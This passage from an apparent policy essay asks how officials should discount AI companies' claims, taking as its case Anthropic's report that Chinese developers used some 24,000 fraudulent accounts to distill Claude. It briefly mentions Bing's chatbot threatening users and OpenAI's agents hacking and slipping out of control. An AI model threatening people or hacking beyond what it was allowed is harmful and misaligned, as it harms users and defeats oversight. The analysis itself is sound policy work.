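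Cain's results suggest that companies might exaggerate more once they have disclosed a conflict of interest. Officials should therefore demand data along with the disclosure, so that they can rely on more than a feeling that the numbers are probably too high. A public list of each company's forecasts and how they turned out would also help. After a few years, officials could use it to estimate how often a company warns when nothing is wrong.

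### Do Chinese companies distill American models on a large scale?

The dispute over distillation is a good test of the procedure because American companies control much of the evidence and would gain from being believed.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that people at DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. That summer, Tarun Chhabra estimated that the American lead would otherwise be closer to 18 months than six to nine.

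Anthropic knows that Chinese developers used Claude heavily through false accounts because it can see the accounts' payments, internet addresses and questions. Outsiders can't see these records. Anthropic can only infer that the developers trained models on Claude's answers, since only the developers know what went into their training data. The 18-month figure is a guess about what would have happened without distillation. Anthropic also recommends that the government punish distillation and perhaps declare it illegal.

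Anthropic would gain from all four claims. A legal ban would protect its main product. If distillation explains why Chinese models have kept up, the lack of a longer lead is no argument against export controls. That explanation would also reassure investors that a cheap competitor is copying Claude rather than matching it independently. But Anthropic had to admit that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its defenses, which is a little embarrassing for a company that sells security. The admission makes this private fact more believable but doesn't support the 18-month estimate.

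Sasha Baker's view that Chinese models would be very capable anyway deserves more weight than Chhabra's estimate, because it weakens the case for a crackdown that would also benefit OpenAI.

DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though it acknowledged that web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The denial is as self-interested as the accusation. A company can also have innocent reasons to send a competitor's model many questions, such as comparing it with its own or using it to write software. These reasons could easily account for 150,000 exchanges but are a less convincing explanation for 13 million, especially through fake accounts. However, the developers had to hide any use because Anthropic had banned them.

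Public research shows that 16 million exchanges with Claude could be enough to improve a model meaningfully. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had greatly improved the reasoning of much smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The reported number of exchanges is 16 times that for MiniMax, about four times for Moonshot, and less than a fifth for DeepSeek. But R1 was far more capable than those smaller models, so they had more to learn from it than a Chinese frontier model has to learn from Claude. American companies also hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is some of the most useful material to copy.

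Several kinds of evidence would go a long way toward settling the question:

- CAISI could examine a random sample of the accounts and compare them with records from OpenAI and Google. If the same people were sending similar questions to all three, product testing would be a less likely explanation.
- American developers could plant rare, distinctive answers in suspicious accounts and then look for them in Chinese models. Many of those models are open-weight, so anyone could repeat the test.
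- Researchers could train two copies of an open model with the same compute, adding 16 million of Claude's answers to only one of them. Chhabra's estimate implies that distillation is worth nine to 12 months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that is about 11 to 14 points. If the answers added only three points, they would be worth less than three months.

The third test needs Anthropic's cooperation, since its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. An offer to cooperate would be mild evidence that the company expects to be proved right. Officials could also watch whether Chinese developers fall behind now that Anthropic checks its customers' location and ownership more strictly, but it will be hard to tell whether the checks or the new rule on renting American chips abroad caused any slowdown, because the checks began on November 12,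 only a week before the rule.

On present evidence, officials should accept that some Chinese developers collected Claude's answers on a large scale, and that at least some of them probably trained on those answers. The effect on the American lead in AI is unknown. That is enough to justify letting American developers share information about suspicious accounts, which has little downside and would improve the evidence, but not a broad law against training on another model's outputs. As Nathan Lambert has warned, such a law could also restrict American researchers.

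### The cost of discounting too much

An official who ignored companies altogether would not be misled by them but would make worse decisions. In Crawford and Sobel's model with a bias of 0.1, the official's average squared error is 0.083 if they ignore the company and 0.031 if they use its vague message. CIA and Air Force analysts made this mistake when they dismissed the Army and Navy's low estimate of Soviet missiles.

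Casper and colleagues worry that governments will make a related mistake by demanding so much proof of a danger that they never act. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. AI companies can also choose what information to release, and Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a full account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. If a regulator must have evidence before it can require companies to provide any, it may wait forever. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce information, such as reporting requirements, which would be useful whether or not the fears prove justified.

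An official can act on a warning without believing it. Suppose an official heavily discounts Amodei's warning about a botnet of AI agents and puts the chance of $200 billion in damage at 1%. The expected loss is still $2 billion, so a measure that halved the risk would be worth up to $1 billion. But a company could use this reasoning to justify almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. The probability estimate therefore has to come from someone with less to gain, and the official should also ask what effects the measure would have if the company is wrong.

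Heavy discounting would also lead companies to reveal less. OpenAI harmed its own interests when it disclosed its agents' hacking and stopped training its newest models. If officials dismiss such a disclosure as marketing, the next company to lose control of its agents will have less reason to report the incident.
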